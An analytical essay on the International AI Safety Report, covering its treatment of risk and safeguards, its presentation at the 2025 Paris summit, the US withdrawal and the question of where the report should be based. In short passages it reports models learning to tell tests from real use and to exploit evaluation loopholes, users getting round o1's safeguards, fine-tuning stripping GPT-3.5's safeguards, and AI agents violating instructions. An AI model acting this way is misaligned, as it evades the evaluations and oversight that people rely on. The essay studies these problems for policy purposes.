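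Assessing marginal risk can miss a gradual increase in total risk if each release is compared only with the last. Suppose every new model raises a risk by 5%, which seems tolerable. After ten releases the risk is 63% higher, although nobody has approved a large increase. The International AI Safety Report therefore says that companies or regulators must first set a fixed limit on the total risk they will accept.

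The International AI Safety Report excludes benefits from its scope, which is awkward here because, as it acknowledges, a decision about whether to release a model has to weigh them too. In practice, it discusses benefits wherever they are hard to separate from the risks, as with open-weight models and drug design, but it measures them less carefully.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments that act on weak evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the evidence dilemma, and illustrates it with students' use of AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Schools could still change their exams afterwards, but an engineered pandemic would leave much less room for correction.

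The report describes two ways to ease the dilemma. In the first, a developer decides in advance which evidence will trigger which safeguards. One company promised to add several layers of protection once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. This approach avoids unnecessary costs, but it works only if tests detect the dangerous ability in time.

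The second approach is to require proof of safety before release. A developer would write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Regulators already require safety cases in fields such as aviation. The burden of proof then falls on the developer, who knows the system best. But a safety case may overlook some dangers, and regulators need enough expertise to notice when it does. Some researchers suggest having outside experts write an opposing "risk case".

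More companies have since taken up the first approach, and twelve published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, although most such measures remained voluntary. But Bengio and colleagues found that models had become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so the evidence meant to trigger safeguards may never appear. Some companies sensibly avoided this problem by adding biological safeguards when they could not rule out danger.

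### What the remedies can and cannot do

Most testing consists of spot checks, in which evaluators try a system in a chosen set of situations. These checks can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out. Companies sometimes gave outside evaluators only a few days with a new model. In red-teaming, testers look for ways to make a system misbehave. This finds more problems but still misses many. For example, users got around o1's safeguards within days of its release.

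In adversarial training, developers create inputs that make a model fail and then train it to handle them. This helps against known attacks, but people could still find new ones with low to moderate effort. Developers may do better by reacting quickly to new attacks. In one study, a system given a single example of an attack blocked more than 95% of similar ones. However, further training can remove a model's safeguards, and ten harmful examples were enough to undo those of GPT-3.5.

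Researchers would rely less on trial and error if they understood how models work inside. Interpretability research had identified patterns in models that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as errors in computer code. But its explanations could be misleading, and attempts to edit a model's behaviour usually had side effects.

Once a system is in use, developers can filter its inputs and outputs, keep logs and require human approval for risky actions. But human approval is too slow for a chatbot with millions of users, and people tend to trust automated decisions too much. Developers can also add watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI-generated content almost perfectly until someone alters it. In one study, simple warning labels raised people's detection of deepfakes from 10.7% to only 21.6%.

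Privacy methods involve similar compromises. Removing personal information from training data is cost-effective, but cleaning web-scale data is still expensive and can miss some of it. Differential privacy adds measured noise during training to limit what a model can learn about any one person, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate. Running AI on a phone keeps personal data off company servers, but only smaller models fit.

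The International AI Safety Report recommends using several methods together because each is imperfect. If three safeguards each missed 10% of attacks, and their failures were unrelated, only 0.1% would get past all three. In practice, one attack may defeat several safeguards at once. Combining safeguards also does little about systemic risks such as job losses, which can arise even when every system works as intended.

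### Why the report gives no risk estimates

Some regulators require nuclear reactor operators to calculate the probability of certain accidents and show that it is below a set limit. Engineers can attempt this because they designed the reactor and can trace how the failure of one part affects the rest. The January 2025 report found no comparable calculation for general-purpose AI.

Training an AI model automatically adjusts billions of numbers. Developers cannot explain what most of them do, so they cannot work out the chance of a failure from its causes. Tests do not give a reliable estimate either, because evaluators can turn a test score into a probability of harm only if they know how people will use the system, and people use general-purpose AI in many unexpected ways. Attackers also search for inputs that the tests missed. Some harms, such as bias, have no agreed measure.

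Some researchers hope to build AI that is safe by design. They would specify which outcomes are unacceptable, build a model of the world that predicts the results of each action, and use a separate program to block any action that could lead to those outcomes. This could provide a mathematical guarantee that holds even in untested situations. The guarantee would depend on an accurate model of the world and a complete list of unacceptable outcomes, and nobody had made the approach work for general-purpose AI. In July 2026 the UN scientific panel warned that there was still no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of agents violating them was accumulating, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

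## Presenting the report in Paris and keeping it going

The UK government published the International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the AI Action Summit opened at the Grand Palais in Paris. Ministers from the UK and France welcomed it in the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, wanted safety to be "baked in from the outset". Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, called safety a crucial foundation for trust and adoption. She said the work should continue in the long term and expected its findings to inform the discussions in Paris.

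Neither minister treated the report as a reason to slow down. In his cover letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) began with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth before turning to the risks.

### How France widened the summit

The summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul had been mainly about the dangers of advanced AI. France kept safety on the agenda but made it one subject among many. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came mostly under trust, along with disinformation and discrimination.

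The Paris meeting was also much bigger. Laura Caroli notes in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, that the UK had limited its summit to 100 people from 30 countries. France brought together more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries.

Investment got the most attention. In his speech at the end of the first day, Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private money for AI in France (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He promised simpler rules and quicker permits for data centres, modelled on the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. He left regulation for the next day's meeting of leaders and did not mention Bengio's report. On the second day Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, announced plans to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe.

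The organisers had other reasons for widening the summit. They credited Bletchley Park with starting work on a scientific consensus, and thought it was time to develop shared technical solutions and standards as well. They also pointed out that only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. The participation figures are a strong argument for a bigger meeting, since a country without an AI industry may care more about access, jobs and its own languages than about American companies' safety tests. The argument about consensus is weaker, because Bengio's team had just reported that experts disagreed about whether loss of control was plausible.

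### Where Bengio presented the report

According to the UK government, the presentation took place at the AI Action Summit. This is true if "the summit" means all the events in Paris from 6 to 11 February.

Bengio presented the report on Thursday 6 February at the École Normale Supérieure, a university in central Paris, according to an AFP story in The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). The next day he gave a plenary talk at the summit's official science conference outside the city. The programme of Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI, Science and Society* lists him as a speaker but doesn't give his subject. The organisers' account, Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025), mentions neither him nor the report.

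He then joined a panel on the science of AI safety at a side event run by the Tony Blair Institute. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) dates the panel to 10 February, though BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* places it before the summit opened. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" report. She said the Chinese translation was about 400 pages long and that she had not finished it. She was joking, but it was also a fair criticism of a document meant for busy officials. The UK government had added summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish to its website by 18 February, a week after the summit ended.

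The best-documented presentation was on 11 February, at an invitation-only event that the French think tank Renaissance Numérique organised with Microsoft and the business group Impact AI. The programme in Renaissance Numérique's *AI Evaluation & Learning from High-Stakes Industries & Technologies* lists Bengio's presentation for 5.45 to 5.55 pm. The leaders' plenary session was scheduled for that morning, so this presentation came too late to inform it.

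Neither the French organisers' press kit nor the foreign ministry's outline of the week, *AI Action Summit* (2025), lists a session on the report. *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025), a preview by the start-up news site Maddyness, does include AI risks and trustworthy AI among the topics planned for the Grand Palais. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York who had contributed to the report, describes sitting on a panel there about trust, governance and companies' commitments in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* (2025). He also saw Bengio present the report, but he does not name the venue.

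Several critics thought the report deserved better:

- Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in a publication about AI policy, complains that the organisers "quite literally" pushed the report into a back room and made it a side event.
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, also writes of a "back room" in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for a British defence think tank.
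- Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, calls it "one of many side events".
- Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet argue in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that France sidelined the scientists who wrote it.

The critics all wanted a summit more like Bletchley Park, and none of them says which room the report was presented in. Still, the programmes support their main complaint. Bengio had plenty of chances to speak, and Caroli calls him "omnipresent" at the side events, but none of these accounts says the report was presented on the main stage, where it would have had the best chance of reaching heads of government.

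Ó hÉigeartaigh exaggerates, though, when he writes in his RUSI commentary that discussions of risk were "excised". Besides McDermid's panel, the organisers had planned a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI and security specialists would practise handling cyber crises. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, was also more positive in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), where she said that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official actions brought no tangible progress. Bengio thought that world leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity".

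In Paris, Bengio departed from the report's neutral tone. On 6 February he said he did not know how people would get through this without government intervention, and that his greatest fear was that humanity could disappear within ten years. Renaissance Numérique's *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (2025) recounts that on 11 February he stressed that the report made no recommendations, but then said that companies lacked incentives for safety, such as legal liability. He was entitled to his opinions, but mixing them with the presentation may have made it easier for sceptics to dismiss a balanced review as one-sided.

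### What the Paris statement left out

The summit ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission (Caroli counts 61). The signatories agreed on six priorities, including wider access to AI, less market concentration and more international cooperation. They also launched a platform for public-interest AI and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

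In a short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. They promise further work on only two subjects, information integrity and transparency. They do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

They do not mention the report either, as Ali Knott of Victoria University of Wellington points out in slides about the summit (Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*). The omission is strange, since the report was one of the main results of the summits they praise.

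The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to an independent scientific panel on AI at the UN, which governments had planned in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. In the same sentence they promised to align governance efforts, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication". The promise covers AI governance in general, and the signatories did not name any project that should give way, though it could mean that they preferred a UN panel to a report run by the UK.

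The drafters had left the report out before Bengio spoke in Paris, so nothing he said there caused the omission. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a draft dated 30 January, the day after the report came out, and Transformer later found the final text identical. The drafters may not have had time to read the full report, but the interim version had been public for eight months, so they could at least have acknowledged the work.

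### Why the UK and the US refused to sign

A UK spokesperson said the statement did not offer enough "practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

The US reasons are known only from press reports and analysts. Caroli writes that the US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the US had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk, so the US had reason to be dissatisfied if *The Times* was right.

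JD Vance, the US Vice President, told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." He warned that hasty legislation could kill AI, criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and offered the US as a partner to other countries. Wildeford agreed with some of Vance's points, such as protecting American chip technology from theft. But he rejected the idea that calls for safety rules mainly serve big technology companies, arguing that those companies mostly lobby against regulation.

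The UK seems to have refused because it wanted more on security and a clearer plan for global governance, and the US because it wanted less global governance.

Campos and Touzet interpret the UK's decision as showing that it was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley Park. This fits the UK's stated reasons and its continued support for the report. But the UK may also have wanted to stay close to the US.

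The UK's refusal to sign had little practical effect on the report, because the statement did not mention it and the UK continued to run the secretariat. But France, China, India and Canada had all signed, so the refusal made the UK look less like a neutral host and strengthened the case for an international one.

### The secretariat and the Key Updates

Days after the summit, the UK renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute continued to host the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

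At the launch, the UK promised to provide the secretariat until governments agreed on a suitable long-term international home, and Bengio was to remain Chair for 2025. The UK set no deadline for the decision, but expected talks at the UN and in the Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test AI, to inform it. The UK later moved the report from the government's website to a separate one.

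The more urgent problem was that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, as Bengio and the lead writers of the next edition, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Reasoning models such as o1 were new when the first edition came out, but by October millions of people were using them every day.

The team responded with Key Updates, shorter reports on recent developments. The first, announced in a press release on 15 October, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk (International AI Safety Report, 2025). The second, announced in a press release on 25 November, covered risk management and technical safeguards (International AI Safety Report, 2025). Some governments helped distribute the updates. For example, the Australian Department of Industry published the first on its website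 as *First key update* (2025).

The updates were a good idea, but their timing was uneven. Policymakers waited more than eight months for the first, then received the second and a full new edition within the next four months. Publishing at regular intervals would have shortened the first wait.

### The second edition and the US withdrawal

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026. The International AI Safety Report (2026) team said the findings would inform discussions at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted later that month.

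More than 100 experts contributed. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) records that 29 countries nominated members of the Expert Advisory Panel, one fewer than before. The missing country is the US, whose Commerce Department had provided a panel member for the first edition. Bengio confirmed that the US commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final text.

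The US has not explained why. It may have objected to something in the text or been withdrawing from international cooperation more generally. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. At the summit in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). This makes a general withdrawal the more likely explanation, although the International AI Safety Report does not govern AI or recommend that anyone do so.

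The withdrawal reduced the report's political support more than its expertise, since the Chair can still appoint American researchers. It still matters because most of the companies whose models the report examines are based in the US. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

### The search for a permanent home

By then the UN had its own scientific panel, which the General Assembly established on 26 August 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner from the Philippines.

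The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety as well as AI science and security. The panel also described a problem very similar to the evidence dilemma.

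The main argument for moving the International AI Safety Report to the UN is that the UN represents almost every country, whereas only 29 countries nominated members for the second edition. The report would also depend less on one government's money and staff. Governments would not have to follow two international assessments that cover overlapping subjects and are led by the same scientist. Caroli found some support for the UN among European officials, who were considering asking for an end to the summits and more focus on existing international bodies, including the planned panel.

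The argument for a separate body is that it could be quicker and more focused. Pouget and colleagues had also recognised this advantage of a narrow scope. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly thought that summits combining extreme risks with economic growth and inclusion would produce weak results on all of them, and that the US would more easily accept a narrow process run with technical and security experts. Campos and Touzet suggested dividing future summits into two tracks, one for the most advanced AI and the other for its public benefits. If that failed, they saw the 1955 Geneva conference as a model, because its technical exchanges about civilian nuclear power helped to start international talks on nuclear safety during the Cold War.

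Some of these arguments have since weakened. The second edition was narrower than the first and still had a UK secretariat, but the US withdrew anyway. A separate body may therefore do little to win American support, though a UN body would probably find it even harder.

The UN panel has also worked faster than critics of large international bodies might have expected. It published its preliminary report ten months after the General Assembly created the panel. In September 2026 it released a brief on that summer's Hugging Face breach. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), this was an unedited advance version. The panel has not yet shown that it can produce a long, fully reviewed report at this speed.

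Moving to the UN would not settle doubts about independence either. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the panel assessed, and the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

The Network of AI Safety Institutes could also host the report. Its members have the technical skills, but they are government bodies, and the network was still new in 2025. Denise Wong of Singapore's institute said at the Renaissance Numérique event that the network had "very few established processes". At the same event, the OECD promised to keep contributing to the report but did not offer to host it.

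In February 2026 the secretariat was still at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to an International AI Safety Report (2026) press release. There appears to have been no agreement on a permanent home by December. Bengio's two positions make it easier to divide the work, with the report examining the risks of advanced AI in depth and the UN panel covering AI's wider effects on society. They may also make a decision on a permanent home seem less urgent. But this arrangement depends heavily on Bengio, and his successors may find it harder to coordinate the two bodies.
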